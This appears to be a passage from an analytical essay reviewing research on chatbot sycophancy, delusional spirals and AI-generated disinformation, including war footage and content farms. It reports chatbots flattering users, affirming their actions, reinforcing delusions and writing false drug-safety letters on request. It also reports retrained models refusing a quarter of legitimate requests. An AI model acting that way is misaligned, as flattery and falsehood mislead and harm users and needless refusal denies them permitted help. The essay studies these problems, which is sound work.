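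*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an agreeable chatbot made users' attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. A disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These shifts are small. A supporter of gun control who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would finish at about 83 after using the agreeable chatbot.

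The third group, which used GPT-4o without special instructions, is the most informative about everyday use. Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would also make attitudes more extreme, but it had no significant effect. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a chatbot takes the user's side on gun control, but gives little evidence that GPT-4o did so by default.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, extended the test to GPT-5 and to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave participants facts that supported or challenged their view, while others only validated or disagreed with them. Agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeable ones did, but only among the chatbots that gave facts. Validation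 affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

This result fits the Bayesian account, in which a chatbot misleads people through its choice of evidence. It also suggests that removing a chatbot's compliments could make it less pleasant to use without making it less misleading.

Participants rated the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both were following instructions to take a side. Talking to an agreeable chatbot also made participants more inclined to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

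### Chatbots and human advisers

People increasingly ask chatbots about their private lives as well as about politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. The study compared advice from 11 models with human judgements and found that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

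That figure is in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative increase. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39 percent of the time. The models did so about 87 percent of the time on average, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 49 percent would have brought them only to 58 percent. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives the range across models as 38 to 55 percentage points above the human baseline. *Are you the asshole?*, a news report on an earlier draft of the study, gave the rates as 39 percent for humans and 86 percent for the models.

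The overall figure of 49 percent also covers a second set of prompts, as Stanford's summary of the study (2026) shows. This set contains 2,000 posts about personal quarrels from the Reddit forum that ELEPHANT also uses. Cheng and colleagues used only posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero and a percentage increase over it cannot be calculated. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 percent of cases. In one post, a group had left their rubbish hanging from a tree in a park because they found no bins. The forum told the writer to take it home, while GPT-4o praised the group's "intention to clean up".

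The 51 percent figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it seems. A model that answered at random would also clear about half of the writers, and every clearance would count as sycophancy because the forum had found them all at fault. To show that a model favours the writer, a test also needs posts where the forum sided with the writer, or the same story told by the other party, as in ELEPHANT. The figure is also an average of widely different results. According to The Decoder, Gemini cleared 18 percent of the writers and Qwen cleared 79 percent.

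The general requests for advice are better evidence of a lean toward endorsement, but their endorsement rate leaves out many of the replies. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, another model sorted each reply by whether it explicitly endorsed the action, explicitly rejected it, or did neither. The 87 percent is a share of only the explicit replies, which for a typical model numbered 885 of the 3,027. Chatbots still endorsed actions far more often than people did when the researchers counted the other replies too.

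Cheng and colleagues also collected 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as pretending to have posted documents earlier or pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed 47 percent of these, again counting only replies that took a side. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

It is also debatable which humans chatbots should be compared with. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, accepted the study's causal findings but questioned its methods and interpretation. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. Their baseline was the judgement of strangers with no stake in the dispute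 being judged. A close friend might be more supportive than a stranger, or more willing to say something unwelcome, and Cheng and colleagues left open which comparison would make chatbots look worse.

### Apology and repair

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test the effects of this kind of affirmation. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply had a warm or a machine-like tone, and the other varied whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns.

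The table gives the difference that a sycophantic reply made, in points on a seven-point scale, with the relative change in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (−28%) |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (−21%) |
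| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

"Repair" meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation, or changing one's own behaviour. Participants stated what they intended to do, but those who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person, which is closer to real behaviour. Half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with three-quarters of the others.

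The effects were much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. This makes sense because they could weigh the chatbot's opinion against their memories, whereas people imagining a stranger's dispute had only a few paragraphs to go on. The last row of the table is therefore the best guide to real use.

Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source changed these effects significantly. Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much.

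The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. In the live chats, one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of unearned approval with the effect of unearned blame. Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants who refused to apologise may have been right, and some who felt guilty may have had no reason to.

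Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval. Rathje and colleagues had a control group, and in their first experiment the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots moved attitudes by similar amounts in opposite directions. If personal conflicts work the same way, about half of the difference in the last row comes from the sycophantic chatbot. This is only a guess, since personal conflicts may well differ from political issues such as gun control. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) later compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, though its title refers to how people experience human interaction, not to what they believe.

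Part of the effect may arise because the sycophantic chatbot rarely encouraged people to consider the other person's point of view. According to the preprint, it did so in fewer than a tenth of its messages, and the disapproving version did so much more often. This finding was exploratory, but it resembles the third experiment on political attitudes, in which people's views shifted when the chatbot supplied facts from only one side.

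### A quarrel and a public falsehood

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot and wrongly concludes that she doesn't owe her brother an apology for leaving him out of a family party. Her judgement has got worse, and her brother may suffer for it. But this is not yet information disorder, because her conclusion is about one party and hardly anyone else has a reason to repeat it. Evidence also may not be able to settle whether she should have invited him, because that depends partly on values.

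Her judgement went wrong because the chatbot left out her brother's side, much as the one-sided vaccine answer left out how rare the serious side effect was. Someone who has come to trust a chatbot with her family troubles may also ask it about vaccines. Cheng and colleagues measured trust but did not test whether it carries over to questions of fact.

Rathje and colleagues' experiments are closer to information disorder, because the topics were public and the chatbots supplied facts about them. But support for gun control is not a false belief, so Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle is still a more direct test of premise 2. The puzzle had a right answer, and most people who grew more confident had got it wrong. The newer experiments show that agreement has a similar effect on matters people care about.

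### Why people go back to the agreeable chatbot

Participants in both studies preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, they rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and the sycophantic chatbot 6 to 8 percent higher for competence and 6 to 9 percent higher for moral integrity. Their average rating of how likely they were to use it again for similar questions was 13 percent higher, which does not mean that 13 percent more people would return. The researchers did not track whether participants returned. Rathje and colleagues have some evidence of behaviour, because their participants chose to talk to sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones.

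Users' ratings can feed these preferences back into training, where even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, admitted that developers had deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality.

Users can't easily correct for this because they don't recognise it. When participants in the live chats wrote down their impressions of the chatbot, similar shares described it as objective or unbiased: 7 percent of those with the sycophantic version and 8 percent of those with the disapproving version. In the experiment that varied the source of the reply, people who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly influenced by a sycophantic reply.

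Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The experiments support part of their argument, that people like being agreed with and want more of it. The rest depends on what companies do with the ratings. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days of its release, so embarrassment can outweigh popularity, at least when the flattery is crude enough for users to complain. A subtler slant would cause less embarrassment. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues examined also scored correction higher on most questions, so ratings don't push every answer towards agreement.

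### Records of delusional spirals

Delusional spirals are the most serious harm that critics attribute to sycophancy. Most of the evidence comes from accounts volunteered by users and their families. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbot conversations, has gathered hundreds of these accounts. The Decoder mentions a Danish psychiatrist who warned of AI-induced delusions and described a dramatic rise in cases.

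Some families have sued chatbot companies. In March 2026, according to The Decoder, Google faced a lawsuit alleging that Gemini had driven a man to suicide. OpenAI faced one alleging that ChatGPT had validated a teenager's suicidal thoughts. These are allegations, not findings. The OpenAI case concerns a different harm from a delusional spiral, since a chatbot can encourage despair without confirming a false belief.

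Chat logs are better evidence than recollections because they preserve what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) classified the messages in such logs. In 37.5 percent of their messages, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 3.6 percent, they claimed that other people admired the user. Reflective summaries, restating what the user had just written, appeared in 36.3 percent.

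Reflective summaries, which therapists use all the time, are not sycophantic by themselves, but chatbots combined them with flattery. They often restated a user's remark, extended it, and then told the user that it was unique or had enormous implications. In one exchange, a user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, and the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". Chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against a belief when it came up.

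These percentages describe conversations that went wrong, so they don't measure how often that happens. They also lack a comparison with logs from users who came to no harm. If chatbots told a third of ordinary users that their business ideas were worth billions, the flattery would still be a fault, but it would not explain why only a minority of people became deluded.

To estimate a rate, researchers have to start with conversations in general. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and, as The Decoder recounts, documented cases where it undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. Some users became emotionally dependent on it or treated it as an authority. Anthropic's paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), put severe cases at fewer than one in a thousand conversations. This is not a rate of delusion, because it counts risky conversations, judged from the text alone,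 and includes distorted values and actions as well as distorted beliefs. Users initially gave some of the problematic conversations good ratings, which bears on the incentive for sycophancy.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions

A person can become deluded while using a chatbot without the chatbot having caused it. Suppose, for illustration, that 25 in every 100,000 adults develop a psychotic illness each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 500 million users, that would be 125,000 people a year. Many of them would presumably discuss their new beliefs with a chatbot, which would keep replying for as long as they wrote, so their logs would be full of delusions. People with delusions may also turn to chatbots because their friends have stopped listening.

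A few hundred accounts, or even many thousands, could therefore arise by coincidence, without chatbots causing any delusions. But the content of the logs makes coincidence less plausible. Repeated assurances of world-changing importance would probably affect someone who was already losing touch with reality. Rathje and colleagues' participants became more certain of their views after one short conversation, and the users in the logs had far more exposure than that. Mehta and colleagues found that users and chatbots each influenced what the other wrote next, which also fits a worsening of delusions better than coincidence.

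It is harder to show that a chatbot made a healthy person deluded. Researchers can't tell from a person's history whether the delusion would have developed without the chatbot, and no ethics board would let them try to induce one. Cheng and colleagues measured whether sycophantic AI made people feel justified in a quarrel. They suggest that "almost anyone" can be susceptible, because the effects held across personalities, demographic groups and attitudes to AI. But almost everyone is capable of feeling justified in a quarrel, so the study provides little evidence about who could come to believe that they had discovered a secret code in prime numbers.

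Chatbots most likely worsen some delusions that have already begun, but how many they start is unknown. To help show this, researchers could compare heavy users with similar people who don't use chatbots, and check whether new cases become rarer after a developer makes a popular model less agreeable. Anthropic concluded that reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because the risk also depends on how the user and the chatbot interact over time.

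### Learning about politics from a chatbot

The best evidence against premise 2 comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, and up to 13 percent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look up political issues or current affairs, and most of them found it accurate.

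In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison. Research with either tool raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones. The changes were small, between 0.08 and 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. People spent about 18 minutes researching both topics with a chatbot and about 20 with a search engine.

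"As effectively" slightly overstates the result. In the trial's statistical model, the effect of researching a topic was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, so to show equivalence, the whole range had to fall between −0.05 and 0.05. The results rule out a large disadvantage for chatbots, but chatbots may have taught people anywhere from about a third less than search did to about half more.

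A second trial, with 1,711 people, tested sycophancy more directly. Some participants used GPT-4o instructed to support whatever they already believed about the issue. Others used GPT-4o instructed to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned, compared with ordinary GPT-4o.

One possible reason is that the trial averaged everyone's beliefs. An agreeable chatbot should make people who already believe a falsehood surer of it and people who reject it surer that it is false, and these changes can cancel out. The trial also measured extremism, but it did so by counting people who crossed from one side of an issue to the other. This measure would miss someone who moved from 5 to 7 on the seven-point scale, which is the kind of change that Rathje and colleagues found.

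But cancelling out can't be the whole explanation. In Batista and Griffiths' model, a sycophantic source leaves people's average belief where it was, so users of the agreeable chatbot should have learned less than users of the ordinary one, but they did not. This may be because Luettgau and colleagues asked people to find out about an issue, and a chatbot that has to answer factual questions will probably supply some accurate facts even while trying to be supportive.

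### Agreeable advice that moderates people

Human Progress carries the abstract of another experiment, in which 1,500 participants made choices in 30 situations from economics and the social sciences with advice from a chatbot. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, using flattering language and offering more reasons for whatever the participant was already inclined to do. On average, its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to the vast majority of predictions in a survey of experts.

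A chatbot's answer can favour a person's view and still leave them less sure of it, because the answer may be more balanced than their own thoughts. Suppose a man is inclined to accept a job and has thought of three reasons to take it and none to refuse. A chatbot lists five reasons to accept and two to refuse. He had already thought of most of the reasons to accept, but both reasons to refuse are new to him, so he may well end up less sure than before.

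Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs when instructed to. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs were nearly immune to evidence. Unlike a general fact-check, a chatbot can respond to the particular details that convinced someone.

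But the researchers had told the model to change people's minds. Although the result shows that people will listen to a chatbot that disagrees with them, it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot would disagree, or that people would choose to talk to one that did. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments preferred not to talk to disagreeable chatbots, and considered them biased. Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories, as GPT-4o did when Costello and colleagues later told it to argue for them.

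### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how one-sided the chatbots were. Chatbots made political attitudes more extreme when they were instructed to affirm the user's view and supplied facts supporting it. GPT-4o without such instructions had no significant effect on extremity, and the mildly sycophantic adviser in the 1,500-person experiment made people more moderate. Everyday sycophancy on public issues may often be too weak to outweigh the new information that comes with it.

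For personal advice, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic version of GPT-4o endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did by default. Its instructions therefore did not exaggerate ordinary chatbot behaviour, although the disapproving version used for comparison was unusually harsh. When the subject is a family quarrel rather than immigration, the chatbot also has only the user's account to work from, with no independent facts that might correct it.

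What people wanted from the conversation probably mattered too. In the British trials they had a research task, while in the live chats they described a conflict from their own side. A person with a strange theory about physics may begin by asking for facts and end up wanting confirmation, and an experiment in which people spend a few minutes on a set task can't capture that change.

Premise 2 is therefore well supported when the chatbot presents one-sided evidence, and less well supported for ordinary questions about public affairs. None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of a delusional spiral, because participants talked to a chatbot for only minutes, about a topic the researchers set or a conflict the researchers asked them to recall.

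## Making false content with general-purpose AI

A sycophantic chatbot misleads one user at a time, but the models behind it can also produce articles, images and videos for an audience of millions. Premise 3 is that these models make false content cheaply for anyone who asks. For this to be true, the models must produce falsehoods on request as well as be cheap to use, because a propagandist would have little use for a cheap tool that refused.

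### Synthetic content and false content

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video generated by an AI system. Much of it is not deceptive. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) sorts the uses of generative AI that came to public attention during the 2024 elections into categories that include informing and campaigning as well as disinforming and defaming. For example, a party can use a model to turn its manifesto into a cartoon without making anything false.

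People can also spread falsehoods without AI. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, people shared a picture that supposedly showed him with a bag over his head but actually showed Saddam Hussein after his capture in 2003. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues list this among falsehoods from AI tools in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, a running record kept by the news-rating company NewsGuard, although they attribute the falsehood to the caption.

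A synthetic image can also start out harmless and later be used to support a false claim. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, people shared an AI-generated picture of a crater as evidence of an Iranian strike. According to EDMO's *The first AI war*, the picture came from an art account and was older than the war. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI-made clip that had circulated since 2025 reappeared in October 2026 with false claims about Ukrainian military losses. The people who reused this content didn't have to generate anything or get past a model's refusal. Even a generator that refused every openly deceptive request would therefore still produce realistic images that other people could miscaption.

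AI can alter genuine material too. In March 2026 the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, shared a satellite image of extensive damage to an American naval base in Bahrain. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, concluded that the image appeared to be based on a real one from February 2025, because three parked vehicles were in exactly the same places in both. Google's watermark detector indicated that a Google AI tool had generated or edited it. Iran had struck the base the day before the image began to spread, so the fake exaggerated a real attack.

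### Who makes it, and why

Some producers of false content intend to deceive. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* cites a report that traced a coordinated campaign to the Iranian regime. The report based this on accounts that posted identical videos and captions at synchronised times. Iran was much weaker militarily than the United States and Israel, and fake footage could make its strikes look more successful than they were. BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* reports that pro-Israeli accounts had also shared disinformation during the war of June 2025.

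Other producers want advertising income. Many AI-written news sites earn money from automated systems that place adverts regardless of what a site publishes. The social network X pays some users according to how many people see their posts, and its head of product said in March 2026 that "99%" of the accounts spreading AI-generated war videos were trying to exploit this scheme. X hasn't published figures that would let anyone check this. Even if the claim is right, Iran could still have a large role, because a state can make one video that thousands of profit-seekers then copy.

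People who publish for money may not care whether a story is true, but they usually intend to deceive readers about where it came from. Their false stories are therefore disinformation even without a political aim, and can still have political effects. Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* quotes a report suggesting that AI-generated falsehoods funded by advertising helped to introduce divisive claims into public debate after the Southport murders in England.

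Ordinary users can also produce falsehoods by mistake. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen and asks a chatbot why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. If the chatbot supplies reasons and the patient passes them on to a friend, the patient unknowingly spreads misinformation.

### What generation makes cheaper

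After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most fake war images were crude. In *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*, Dale recalls photoshopped pictures and mislabelled clips from video games, films and old news reports. Someone who wanted to fake an attack had to find footage that roughly fitted the story, but can now describe the attack to a video generator. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher quoted by BBC Verify, said that work that once required professional video production now takes minutes.

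Text generation saves the operators of fake news sites the work of reporting, translating and rewriting. Early in 2024, Google's alert service began sending the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach to news sites he had never heard of, and he discovered that the reporters named in their bylines didn't exist. According to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), the articles were either French translations of pieces from outlets such as Politico and Euronews or AI paraphrases of real journalists' work.

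The same approach works for video. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network of channels about the war in Ukraine that used synthetic presenters, fabricated headlines and scripts from language models. On 2 January 2026, one of these channels claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port at Mykolaiv. A conventional channel would have needed a writer and someone willing to appear on camera. A producer can also have a model rewrite a script for another country or political group, so reaching each additional audience takes little extra work.

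The savings are harder to quantify. Fenimore Harper's *Red Team Report* describes an exercise in which a communications company acted as a propagandist, and its headline figure is £100 for ten hours of misinformation. Without the cost of making equivalent material by hand, that figure doesn't show how much AI saved.

Production costs matter because creators may earn very little per view. Graham estimates that X might pay 8 to 12 dollars for every million times that verified users see a creator's posts. If a producer paid someone 200 dollars for a day's work on a fake video, verified users would have to see it between about 17 and 25 million times to cover that cost. A video that takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing to generate could be profitable with a far smaller audience, and the producer could make dozens in the same day. At these rates, the business depends on generating videos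 in bulk or on a few enormous successes, although Graham calls viral AI content "basically a money printer" for creators who qualify for payment.

### The Tylenol letters

A model that detected false premises and refused to build on them would be less useful for making falsehoods, whether or not the user meant any harm. Chen and colleagues tested whether models do this, using 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name. Earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly. The researchers asked the models for a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. This advice makes no sense because the two are the same drug.

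The table shows how often each model wrote the letter, and how often it refused after the researchers told it that it could and prompted it to recall how the two names were related.

| Model | Wrote the letter | Refused with both prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | at least 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% | 92% |

Some press coverage understated how often the last model complied. Farrant, in *AI models' bias toward flattery risks spreading false medical information, study warns*, reports 42 percent as one Llama model's compliance rate, but that was its refusal rate.

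When the researchers gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o permission to refuse, the models refused a little over 60 percent of the requests. When the researchers also added the prompt about the drug names, the models refused 94 percent and explained that the two names meant the same drug. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, refused without giving the right reason in 66 percent of cases, so a confused patient would not have learned what was wrong with the request.

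Prompts like these are limited because somebody has to anticipate which fact the model needs to recall. Chen and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of good refusals. In tests on cancer drugs that were not among the examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12 to 100 percent, and Llama's from 30 to 99 percent. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79 percent of cases and Llama in 70 percent. The models also improved on equivalent names for singers, writers and places, and their scores on general tests of knowledge hardly changed.

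Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not cause excessive refusal, but their own test gives some reason to doubt this. Of the 20 legitimate requests they wrote, half of them based on real drug safety recalls, the retrained GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and the retrained Llama 12. Both models explained their refusals, but refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests would annoy users and make developers reluctant to release the model. Twenty requests are also too few to estimate the refusal rate precisely.

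The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates don't indicate how current products behave. In the drug tests, the larger Llama model refused more often than the smaller one, but GPT-4o did no better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in medical diagnosis, cites a later finding that larger models are more resistant. It adds that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, may rationalise a user's false belief.

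### Sycophancy or a failure to refuse

Chen and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy because the models could recognise the premise as false and still went along with the belief the request implied. They seem to have hesitated over the word, though, since the abstract of their preprint, *When Helpfulness Backfires*, uses "baseline compliance" where the journal version has "baseline sycophancy".

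The letters were sycophantic only if they depended on what the user seemed to believe. The drug experiment can't show whether they did, because every request in the main test asked for a letter that couldn't be written without the false premise. The models may have been deferring to the user's apparent belief or just following an instruction. A researcher could separate these explanations by sending the same request from a user who thinks the drugs are different and from one who says they are identical but wants the letter anyway. If a model wrote the letter equally often for both, the user's belief would have made no difference, and the fault would be a failure to refuse.

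One result suggests obedience rather than agreement with the user. GPT-4 and GPT-4o never refused the plain request, but they refused most requests when the prompt allowed them to, although the user's apparent belief about the drugs was the same. Obedience and agreement may still have a common origin, since training that rewards apparent helpfulness could encourage both. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as possibly "an artefact of helpfulness taken to the extreme", because a model appears more helpful when it assumes that the user is right.

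This distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. If a confused patient asks for the letter, a model can write it and add a note that the two drugs are the same, which may be enough to prevent harm, but a fraudster would delete the note and publish the letter. A chatbot can also dispute a false claim in an argument and still write it up on request. In the Brennan Center's tests, chatbots kept disputing election conspiracy theories, yet Grok drafted election falsehoods when asked. Even a model that usually refuses may comply when a user presents a harmful request as part of an innocent task.

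### The 2024 elections

Experiments show what models will do when researchers ask, but not how much false content other people make. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, tried to find out by recording incidents involving generative AI in all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It recorded 215 incidents, and 80 percent of the countries had at least one. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) reports that 90 percent of the incidents involved creating content, such as audio messages, images, videos and social media posts.

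IPIE found no known source for 46 percent of the incidents. Candidates and parties produced 25 percent, foreign actors 20 percent, and others 9 percent. Candidates and parties were thus responsible for almost half of the incidents with a known source. The database includes honest campaigning, however, so these figures don't show that politicians produced most of the falsehoods. Foreign actors may well be over-represented among the incidents with no known source, because they have good reason to hide, while candidates often put their names on their material.

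An average of about four incidents per country seems very low for a year in which hundreds of millions of people had access to these tools. This is partly because IPIE (2025) built the database from media reports. A recording that clones a famous politician's voice is likely to make the news, but journalists may never notice an AI-written post or a message in a private group. The share of incidents that IPIE classed as harmful, 69 percent, may also be too high, because reporters have less reason to write about harmless uses, such as a campaign translating its leaflets with AI. The database is better evidence of how widely the practice had spread by 2024 than of how much content there was.

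### AI-written news sites

NewsGuard had identified 3,006 AI content farms in 16 languages by 17 March 2026. It counts a site if it publishes a substantial amount of AI-generated content without significant human oversight, looks like the work of human journalists and does not clearly disclose its use of AI. The total had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*.

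Some of that acceleration may come from better detection. If the total slightly more than doubled in a year, NewsGuard added an average of roughly 130 sites a month, well below the latest rate. But in March it launched a system with Pangram Labs, whose software flags likely AI sites for human analysts to review. Faster searching would raise the monthly figure even if people were creating sites at the same pace.

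NewsGuard's total is also probably far too low. Manach has found more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, about five times NewsGuard's total for all languages. He may use a looser definition, but a gap that large suggests NewsGuard has missed many sites. Jordaan reports that fewer than 300 operators run most AI news sites.

A site can meet NewsGuard's criteria without publishing anything false, although NewsGuard finds that these sites often originate false claims. For example, a site that translates accurate Politico articles and publishes them under an invented byline would qualify. It steals from the real journalists and deceives readers about who wrote the articles, but it doesn't necessarily misinform them about the news. The number of sites also doesn't show how many people read them. Many operators write for search rankings and AI search tools, so some of their pages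 may matter mainly because chatbots use them as sources.

### Footage of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first two weeks of fighting, *The New York Times* identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war, according to The Decoder's *AI generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Some showed explosions in Tel Aviv that never happened and protests by soldiers who don't exist.

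The number of different fakes gives little idea of how many people saw them. BBC Verify found a single AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in more than 300 posts, which were shared tens of thousands of times. Another, of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper in flames, had tens of millions of views. Together, the examples BBC Verify found had hundreds of millions of views. A few fakes can account for a large part of such a total. In the war of June 2025, the three most viewed had passed 100 million views combined. But views are a poor measure of influence, since they count people who scrolled past, watched repeatedly or recognised the fake.

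Brookings compared AI content with other disputed content using X's Community Notes, where users add context to posts they consider misleading. Notes that mentioned AI made up 1.5 percent of the total around the 2024 American election and 7 to 8 percent in early 2026. More than 5,000 of these notes were written after the war began. But the war doesn't explain the whole increase, because the share had already been rising for about two months, partly after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia.

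These figures could be too high or too low. The search terms included "bot" and "palm" (PaLM was a Google model), so the count may include notes about automated accounts or even palm trees. Some users also wrongly labelled genuine footage as AI-generated. But the method misses any fake that fooled everyone who saw it, and everything on other platforms. A rise in the figures could also reflect growing suspicion of AI rather than more AI content.

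Even with the increase, more than nine in ten notes didn't mention AI. Fact-checkers see a larger share. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reported in October that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Fact-checkers choose striking or widely shared claims, so this isn't an estimate for the internet as a whole. Still, more than three-quarters of the falsehoods Full Fact examined were made using older methods.

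Many AI fakes are also fairly trivial, such as a video of a nonexistent charging port for the next iPhone. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examined 112 pieces of false or misleading AI content that people in Britain saw between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact judged that 59 percent had little or no potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health, and that the other 41 percent had substantial potential. These are judgements about what might happen, and the sample wasn't designed to represent all AI content.

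Premise 3 is therefore well supported as a claim about what people can make and how easily. The evidence is weaker that easy generation has increased the total amount of falsehood. Dale found older kinds of fakes circulating alongside the new ones in the Iran war, which suggests that AI added to the supply. But someone who posts an AI-generated explosion might otherwise have posted one from a video game, and counting AI fakes can't show how often that would have happened.

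## Whether people believe AI-generated falsehoods

A fabricated video can change people's minds only if they see and believe it. Premise 4 is that people see and believe such videos, or that the existence of these fakes leads them to distrust true content.

### From seeing to acting

In early March 2026, Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a video of missiles raining down on Tel Aviv. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports that the video was an AI-generated fake, shared by hundreds of accounts and watched by tens of thousands of people. Araud apparently believed it. Nobody knows how many of the other viewers did, and few of those outside Israel could have acted on it if they did.

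People who see a falsehood may not believe it. They may share a story they doubt because it is funny or because it embarrasses a politician they dislike, and they may believe a falsehood but do nothing about it. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes research in which fact-checks reliably corrected false beliefs but had a negligible effect on how people felt about a candidate or planned to vote. Acquiring a false belief may likewise have little effect on how someone votes.

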